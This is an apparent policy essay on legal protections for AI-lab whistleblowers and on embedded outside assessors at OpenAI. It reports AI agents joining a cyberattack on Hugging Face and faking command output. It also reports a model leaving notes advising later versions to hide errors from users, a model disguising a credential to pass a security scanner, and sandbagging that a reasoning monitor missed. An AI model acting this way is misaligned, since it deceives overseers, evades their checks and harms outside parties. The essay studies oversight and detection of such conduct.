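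Some people will instead report anonymously, and these reports appear harder to confirm, based on NAVEX's figures. Others may stop writing their concerns down. If an engineer raises a concern only in conversation, a later investigator won't be able to establish what she predicted.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff are now afraid. Korbak said former colleagues told him they feared raising safety concerns and talking to third parties. Wang worries that staff will be too afraid to tell the new outside assessors "what's really going on". These reports are second-hand and come from people in a dispute with the company, although a frightened employee might trust them. thezvi noted in October that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals, which could reflect fear or respect for an employment matter.

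The rules for outside assessors could add to the problem. Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without the company's prior approval, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, which helps an assessor who knows whom to ask for, but not an engineer who wants to raise a concern without her employer finding out.

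No published survey appears to have asked staff across the frontier developers whether they had kept a safety concern to themselves. Such a survey could measure the fear better than these anecdotes. To be useful, it should be run by someone outside the companies and ask about behaviour: "In the past year, did you have a concern about a model that you decided not to raise? Why?" Repeating it would show whether the answers change after events such as the October dismissals. OpenAI could also compare how many reports its Integrity Line received before and after October 1, and what share were anonymous. If the total fell and the anonymous share rose, the researchers would probably be right about the chilling effect, whatever the truth about their own conduct.

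### Why a safety motive doesn't excuse every disclosure

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its secrets. A rival could save months of work by learning how a new model was designed, and a foreign government might want the same information. The case of the engineer charged in October over a hidden recording device suggests that the company's own staff can also be a threat. According to the Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. No court has ruled on the charges. But a company that had found a recorder in an executive conference room would be foolish to ignore signs of a leak just because the suspects worked on safety.

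Disclosure can also make AI less safe. If an employee warned about a more capable model whose reasoning nobody could read, and revealed how to build it, other developers might copy the design. Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems in October, but still told its employees not to share model architectures with them because of the high risk of a leak.

An employee can often give a warning without revealing a model's secret design. She could tell an assessor that a monitor misses far more known cases of misbehaviour with the new model than with the last one. This would be enough to show that something had gone wrong, but it might not show that the new design was responsible. Someone with permission to see the design would have to investigate that.

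Secrecy is easier to defend when employees know the rules in advance. The fired researchers asked for clear rules about outside groups, and OpenAI says it strongly agrees with their recommendations. The rules could list the apps staff may use, the subjects they may discuss and the person who can approve an exception. They could also bar the company from firing anyone for acting within a written approval. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and OpenAI says he broke its rules on sensitive information. If the company had recorded what he was allowed to share, a board member could compare that record with what he sent.

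## Which warnings does the law protect?

An American company can fire most employees for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid. An engineer who objects to a training method therefore needs a law that covers both what she says and who she tells. Most US whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking, but very little about how a developer trains a model is illegal.

### When the company may have broken a law

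Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, bars employers from punishing an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, even if she turns out to be wrong. She can report it to a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. But the law doesn't cover contractors, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that AI companies often hire them to test their models for dangers.

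This general law became more useful to AI staff in January 2026, when California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect and created new duties that a company can violate. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

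Any employee who reasonably believes her company has broken one of these rules can report it. If the framework promises that staff check every training environment and nobody checked the engineer's, she may have a violation to report, even though nothing in the environment is illegal. This lets staff partly enforce a policy the company adopted voluntarily, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less in writing.

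A lawsuit against xAI shows why it matters whether a warning concerns lawbreaking. According to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's blog post, Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 as an early member of its post-training team. He lost his job in September 2025, days before he planned to present his safety findings to the company's leaders, and sued in June 2026. SB 53 took effect after he left, so he will probably have to rely on the older law. He would then have to show that he reasonably believed he was reporting a violation, and being right that Grok was unsafe might not be enough.

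Section 1102.5 also protects employees who give information about a violation to a public body that is already conducting an inquiry. Nolan reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the start of October 2026 as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models.

### When the danger is lawful

SB 53 also protects some warnings about lawful conduct. The text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. The employee can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to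 investigate the problem.

A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition probably includes most employees whose work relates to safety, and perhaps everyone in information security, but a court could limit it to a small team. The law might not cover an engineer who builds training environments, even if she is the first to notice the danger.

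The definition of catastrophic risk is a bigger obstacle. The engineer must be warning of a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

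Many of the best-known warnings would fail this test. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of event the law covers, a cyberattack that agents carried out without orders, but nothing reported about it suggests harm on that scale. An employee who had predicted it exactly would still have needed reasonable cause to believe that something far worse could follow. This part of the law wouldn't have protected the testers who disliked the sycophantic ChatGPT, because encouraging a user's delusions isn't one of the three routes, and deaths after separate conversations wouldn't be a single incident.

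Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe another dispute that would probably fall outside SB 53. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Child safety isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so her protection would depend on whether she had reported a violation of some other law.

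The law's list of critical safety incidents is more relevant to the dispute about readable reasoning. The list, quoted in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. But the definition excludes deception in an evaluation designed to produce it, so the tests in which OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to hide what it was doing wouldn't qualify. A researcher who warned that a new design would make such deception harder to catch would again have to show a catastrophic risk.

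### The anonymous channel, and what happens after retaliation

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report these dangers and violations internally. The company must update the employee who made a report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report.

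For these concerns, the law goes beyond OpenAI's published policy by requiring regular updates and reports to directors. But it doesn't require anyone to pause a training run, and a short run could end before the first update.

An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. Suppose she honestly misreads test results and reports a danger that a competent colleague would have ruled out. If her employer identifies and punishes her, she may have no claim under SB 53, even though she used the channel properly. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

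An employee who qualifies has a strong position in court. She first has to show that her warning probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. If the judge thinks it 60% likely that the company would have fired her anyway for missing deadlines, that would be enough under the usual civil standard, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. It would probably not be enough under SB 53, because clear and convincing evidence requires a considerably higher probability.

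She can also ask for an injunction, a court order that might stop the company from dismissing her while the case continues. The court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

The state's own penalty is much weaker. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower protections, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in less than 11 minutes. The prospect of damages and an embarrassing trial probably deters companies more, but only if the employee is willing to sue.

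The public can't yet judge how well any of this works. SB 53 requires the attorney general, starting in January 2027, to publish anonymised totals of the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. Those totals will leave out warnings that employees gave only to their managers. The quarterly reports that directors receive are internal.

### Broader protection in New York and Illinois

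New York already protects the kind of warning that SB 53 mostly leaves out. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers an employee who reports conduct by her employer that she reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal. The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and it also protects former employees and many independent contractors. An employee normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. Exceptions include cases where she reasonably fears that managers would destroy evidence or that someone is in imminent and serious danger.

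New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires transparency from frontier developers but has no whistleblower section. It still helps employees indirectly, because they can report violations of it under section 740.

Illinois also protects some warnings. Since 2025, its general Whistleblower Act has covered employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, whether they tell a public body or a supervisor. SB 315, the state's frontier safety law, adds new duties, and staff could report violations of them in the same way.

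These general laws are more useful to the engineer than California's, but she would normally have to work in New York or Illinois to rely on them, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco.

### What Congress may add

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give employees nationwide similar rights. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), he tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and the bill was still pending in early November.

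The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger". This last phrase might not cover a first warning, because a manager who has just been told about a dangerous reward hasn't yet failed to respond. A court could reasonably treat continuing the training run as a failure, but the bill would be clearer if it protected reports of the danger itself.

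LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) explains that, under the bill, an employee could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or her boss. If the company retaliated, she could get her job back and twice the pay she had lost. The bill would also stop companies from using an agreement signed before the dispute to force her into private arbitration. It would offer no reward for reporting, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for people who expose securities fraud.

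Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lawmakers were still negotiating that bill at the start of December. If the final version leaves out the protections and the separate bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again in the next Congress.

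Congress could also weaken California's existing protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a federal package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with national rules. Those states' general whistleblower laws would probably survive, but employees would have fewer state rules to report violations of. The FRONTIER Act is the part of the package that covers the most capable models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a new version of the act that would override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

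### What European law protects

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act, starting on August 2, 2026. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer because of a report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California doesn't protect relatives in this way, which could discourage people from reporting in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

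In Europe, a warning must concern a breach of the law to be protected, but a breach is easier to find there than in most of the United States. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks to public health, safety or security, among other things. A risky training method isn't illegal in itself, but using it without assessing the risk might be. A researcher in Paris who learns that nobody assessed the risk therefore has something to report. Her case is weaker if the company did assess it and she disagrees with the conclusion, although the EU's whistleblower directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording.

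A whistleblower in the EU can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, launched an online tool for reporting suspected breaches. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it. They can stay anonymous, write in any official EU language and receive replies through the tool.

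A researcher in San Francisco could also use it, but doing so would do little to protect her job, because Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local rules, not European ones.

Developers who sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's listed signs of such a culture include not retaliating against people who give authorities well-founded information about systemic risks, and telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year. Because the code refers to risks rather than breaches, it comes close to covering warnings about dangers that break no law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. But these signs aren't legal rights, so an employee couldn't sue a company merely for lacking them.

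### One concern, told to three people

Suppose a researcher at a large developer in San Francisco learns that her company will start penalising a model when its written reasoning mentions cheating. She thinks this may teach the model to cheat without writing about it. The plan is legal and doesn't contradict anything the company has published.

She tells her manager. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect her, because she isn't reporting a violation. SB 53 does if she is a covered employee and has reasonable cause to believe that the hidden cheating creates a catastrophic danger. Her case for protection would be stronger if she could point to earlier experiments in which models hid their cheating after being penalised for it, and explain how a model that did this could carry out a cyberattack undetected. If she says only that the method will make the model less trustworthy, her employer could probably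 fire her without breaking either law.

If she then reports to California's attorney general, SB 53 protects her under the same conditions and to the same extent. It also covers reports to a "federal authority" but doesn't define the term, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that it may not include a member of Congress. SB 53 wouldn't protect her if she told the Office of Emergency Services about a danger that breaks no law, even though developers must send their incident reports there. The law doesn't guarantee her anonymity or confidentiality outside the company, so she should find out how an agency will handle her name before she sends anything.

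Finally, she tells an outside safety group. When OpenAI dismissed the three researchers in October 2026, reports said they had shared confidential information with such a group, which they deny. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, who said afterwards that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one. He also said this didn't settle whether OpenAI was right to fire the three.

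SB 53's list of recipients for protected warnings doesn't include the public. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* describes the law as protecting employees who "warn the public", which could lead someone into a serious mistake. If the company has asked the researcher to work with the safety group, she can rely on that permission, but she depends on the company's rules rather than a whistleblower law.

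Her position would be different elsewhere, or if Congress passed the federal bill:

| Law | She tells her manager | She tells a regulator | She tells an outside safety group |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | No protection without a suspected violation | No protection without a suspected violation | No protection |
| California, SB 53 | Protection if she is a covered employee and reasonably fears a catastrophe | The same, if she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | No protection |
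| New York, section 740 | Protection if she reasonably fears a substantial and specific danger | The same, normally after she tries to tell her employer | No protection |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Probably protection for a substantial and specific danger | Probably protection for the same danger | No protection |
| EU directive | Protection if she reasonably suspects a breach | Protection if she reasonably suspects a breach | No protection for a private disclosure |

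The European rule has an exception for some people who go public about a breach. The directive protects them if they have reported it to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. To qualify, the researcher would have to suspect a breach of the AI Act, and a private conversation with a safety group wouldn't count as going public.

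### Should the law protect warnings about lawful conduct?

The best argument for broader protection is that laws lag behind the technology. Nobody could have written a rule in 2020 about penalising a model's written reasoning, because the practice didn't exist. If employees can safely report only violations, regulators will hear least about the newest dangers. Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, a podcast episode with Bullock, presents the federal bill as a light-touch way to give the government more information about AI risks. The bill wouldn't ban any training method or require a company to follow an employee's advice.

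Companies can object that employees who report lawful conduct may expose valuable secrets. This is a serious objection to protecting disclosures regardless of who receives them, and it reasonably supports Bullock's doubts about outside groups, which may have no legal duty to keep a secret. It is a weaker objection to protecting disclosures to the government, since officials can be punished for leaking trade secrets.

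A 2016 federal law lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher concerned about lawful conduct might therefore be safer describing what the model does than handing over its design. Congress could extend the law to cover reports of substantial and specific dangers. It could also require agencies to keep such reports confidential, which would help both the company and the employee.

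The law that protects federal civil servants has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades. This history counts against another objection, that the phrase is too vague for a company to know which warnings are protected. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. In one well-known case, Teresa Chambers, the head of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post that she had too few officers. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that her statements about thin patrols and accidents on a busy parkway were a protected disclosure.

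In such cases courts consider how likely, how soon and how severe the harm would be, and they don't protect warnings about dangers they consider speculative. An engineer who brought transcripts and could explain what would probably happen next would have a fair chance of meeting this broader standard, but one who had only read the scoring code might not, even if she was right. A general complaint that a company is moving too fast would almost certainly fail.

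An employee would find SB 53's threshold harder to apply, even though it looks more precise. She may have good evidence that a reward teaches a model to evade monitoring but no way to tell whether the first accident would injure 5 people or 500. The Institute for Law & AI notes that, as written, the law seems to treat a risk of 49 deaths as too small to report. A company would also struggle to predict how a court would apply the threshold, so replacing it with the older phrase would reduce certainty only slightly.

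Critics can also object that broad protection would encourage weak claims. Many warnings will be wrong, as most were in the earlier worked example. But if the law protected only warnings that came true, employees couldn't know beforehand whether it covered them, and most would have good reason to stay quiet. Requiring a reasonable belief is a better way to limit weak claims, because an employee can check her evidence before she speaks.

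The more worrying case is an employee who expects to lose her job for poor work and files a safety report to protect herself. Under SB 53's burden of proof, a company with honest reasons but poor records could lose in court. This risk is real and would hurt small companies more than OpenAI. A company can reduce it by recording performance problems as they arise, and SB 53 lets it discipline an employee for conduct unrelated to her claim even while an injunction is in force. A false alarm also wastes only the time a regulator spends reading it, unless the regulator acts on it without checking.

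Checking whether a warning is right may be the hardest part. The Institute for Law & AI argues that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that involves no violation of the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Both would also need specialists who can evaluate a claim about a training method. Without them, the state could protect the job of a researcher who raises a warning but couldn't judge whether her company should stop the training run.

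## Can outside assessors check a warning?

California's attorney general would need specialists to check the engineer's warning about her training environment. Such specialists already work at groups like METR and Apollo Research, but they can check the warning only if a developer gives them access. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to admit four such groups as embedded assessors, outside evaluators with inside access to a company's models, records and staff.

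### What an outsider would need

The engineer thinks the environment rewards agents for getting around access restrictions. An outsider who tested only the finished model might find that it often gets around them, but couldn't tell whether the environment was the cause. The model might also behave well only because it recognises the test.

An outside assessor would want checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at different stages of training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a dangerous tendency could appear partway through training and no longer be visible by the end. If the model got around restrictions much more often at one checkpoint than at the one before, the assessor should look at what it trained on between the two.

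The reward records would show what the training encouraged. Suppose agents attempted a task 1,000 times and got around the restriction in 40. If those 40 attempts earned an average of 0.9 points and the rest averaged 0.3, training was teaching the model to get around the restriction. If the 40 averaged only 0.1, training was discouraging it, and the engineer was wrong about the reward.

Monitoring logs could show whether the habit had spread to other work. Apollo also wants a record of how the developer responded to problems during the run. If staff see alarming reasoning and train the model on examples of nicer reasoning, that may be a sensible fix, but doing it many times may in effect teach the model to hide its reasoning. An outsider could learn that this had happened only from the record.

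Private conversations with staff would save assessors a lot of searching, because the engineer knows which of thousands of environments to examine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, run the models involved and search the training data. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing part of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

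### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had much less than this when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit but invited them back twice, first to answer questions about the data and then to give them a fuller set of transcripts. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

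The extra visits improved the report. The researchers had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the cheating. They might have published the mistake if they had left after two days.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at July 7 to 13. METR gives June 26 as the formal start of the review period, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed were from July 7 or later. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how good its own investigation was.

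The researchers could therefore describe what the agents did that week and the reasons they gave, but not whether training had taught them to do it. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack under slightly different conditions, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. If an engineer had warned about the rewards in April, this investigation could not have shown whether she was right.

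Three people also couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they relied on AI models, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one case, the AI's summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR saw no evidence that the AI had done this on purpose.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general terms of the engagement. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. But METR could tell readers if OpenAI had removed something important, and it said OpenAI had not, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

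METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and contradicted the company's simpler explanation of the agents' motives, so some LessWrong readers went too far in arguing that nobody should call such a report independent. But they were right that METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

In a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood got deeper access but less freedom to publish. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher between July 21 and August 11. The two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. This time, the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had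 removed.

### The promises of September

On September 12 Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

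OpenAI described its commitment under the accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could allow such assessments without letting assessors talk freely to any of its engineers. When OpenAI announced its assessors in November, it cited the accord rather than Altman's promise, which thezvi takes as a sign that the company is retreating to the weaker commitment.

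Before Anthropic made its pledge, David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing some of its monitoring and security systems, with staff available to answer his questions, according to 4o4 AI's *Red-teaming Anthropic’s internal agent monitoring systems*. The access Anthropic gave METR staff in October shows that it has at least begun to keep the pledge. But it bans sharing model architectures with them, which would hinder any check of a warning that a new architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to read.

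### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16. Besides METR and Apollo, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. All four can publish findings after OpenAI removes confidential information.

| Assessor | What it will examine first | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; agreed models and periods; approved staff only |
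| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run; a broader test of monitoring still depends on agreeing its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's assignment comes closest to what the engineer needs. Within that one run, METR can test checkpoints, read training attempts and monitoring records, and choose what to look for. METR could find out whether she was right if her environment was part of that run, but would have no agreed way to check if it was in another. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is smaller.

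Apollo's terms for publication are better than those of the summer review of monitoring. Apollo will write two reports, one on what training encouraged and one on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential details, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for something to be left out just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing details weaken its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

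A four-month project won't finish in time to stop a training run that ends in two weeks. But it could show whether an earlier warning was right, which would help managers decide how seriously to take the next one.

### How evidence could refute Apollo's four claims

Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions.

Reward records could refute the claim that training did not incentivize subversion if subversive attempts regularly scored higher than honest attempts at the same tasks. A few subversive attempts wouldn't be enough to refute it, because low scores discourage the behaviour. UA.News reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising later versions of itself to hide errors from users. An assessor should check whether attempts with such notes scored higher than attempts without them.

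Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises a July 2026 finding that the reinforcement learning that developers use on their real models makes the models more inclined to do whatever they think will be rewarded. This isn't subversion, but it could lead to subversion if a monitor prevented a model from getting a high score.

*Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.* Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. One clear, reproducible case would refute the claim, but a lack of cases is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a training method, tested with Apollo, that cut the rate of covert actions in the company's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement might reflect models getting better at recognising tests.

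On July 9, 2026, Apollo reported finding no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Two days later, agents running on Sol joined the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo wasn't necessarily wrong, because those agents rarely tried to deceive people, and most of the attackers ran on a different model. But anyone who took the result to mean that Sol would stay within its limits would have been wrong.

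*Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.* A single confirmed attempt would refute this claim, so the definition of subversion matters a great deal. In the spring, OpenAI's long-horizon model disguised a credential to get past a security scanner, then told the user what it had done. Someone could call that subversion of a safeguard, or argue that it doesn't count because it wasn't covert. Apollo will need to decide how to classify such cases before it sees the results, and state which models and months it covered.

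An outside assessor should also compare transcripts with separate server records. In the July attack, more than 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained output that agents had faked to make it look as if they had run a different command. These were small, obvious experiments, but an assessor who reads only transcripts could miss a more skilful fake.

*Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.* The strongest evidence against this claim would be a subversion attempt that a monitor reading the model's reasoning missed but other records revealed. OpenAI has found something close to this in GPT-6 Astra. When testers told the model to answer badly and hide that it was doing so, such a monitor usually failed to catch it. To defend the claim for Astra, OpenAI would have to show that the model is much easier to catch when nobody has told it to hide, or that other monitors catch what this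 one misses.

The third claim depends partly on the fourth. Finding no attempts in months of internal use is reassuring if monitors would catch 90% of them. If monitors would catch only 10%, ten attempts could easily have gone unnoticed, since the chance of missing all ten would be about 35%.

### Can staff use the assessors to dissent?

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

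Suppose the engineer is on the approved list and tells Apollo that her environment gave full reward for getting around a restriction, and that her manager knew and refused to pause the run. Apollo could verify the first claim in the reward records and publish it, subject to redaction. But if the manager told her of his refusal in a meeting, Apollo may have only her word for the second, and OpenAI would have to confirm that its own manager had overruled her. The rule is therefore a much bigger obstacle to reporting how managers treated a warning than to checking whether it was correct.

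OpenAI has a reasonable case for some restriction. Employees can misremember, repeat rumours or hold a grudge, and a false statement in an assessor's report would be taken more seriously than the same statement on social media. But OpenAI could reply to errors in the report itself, and requiring its confirmation gives it a partial veto over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

OpenAI also chooses the approved employees, although Apollo can suggest names. Even if OpenAI chose honestly, it could miss the employees who are worried. If 5 of the 100 people working on a run shared a concern and OpenAI picked 10 at random, there would be a 58% chance that it picked none of the 5. An employee who isn't on the list can't use Apollo as a confidential channel, because Apollo must involve OpenAI first. She also might not want to approach Apollo after OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact in October.

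### Is a limited pilot good enough?

Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots", and that none could read OpenAI's Slack. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. thezvi writes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

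The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. There are indeed no settled standards, but OpenAI could have drawn on existing work. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI, an auditing organisation led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, had already published a framework with four levels of assurance.

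A better argument for starting small is that some secrets are much harder to contain than others. Apollo points out that training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a company can keep it on its own computers and limit how much leaves. But a design idea may take two sentences to explain, and an assessor who has read it can't forget it. A company's Slack messages probably contain many such ideas. Outsiders also have to learn how to assess a training run, and they can't learn without access. In July, months before these agreements, Apollo itself proposed beginning with old runs or small slices of data.

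These reasons better justify limiting what assessors can see than limiting which employees they can talk to. Financial auditors routinely handle confidential information, and Apollo's team will already have access to training data, rewards and unreleased models. OpenAI could let any employee speak privately to one named assessor about what a model does, keep architecture off limits, and review only what the assessor wants to publish. Some risk of a leak would remain, but an engineer could point Apollo to the right environment without first telling the company that she had a complaint.

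OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second project of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. An outsider could then begin to check what happens when a test supports a warning shortly before a planned launch.
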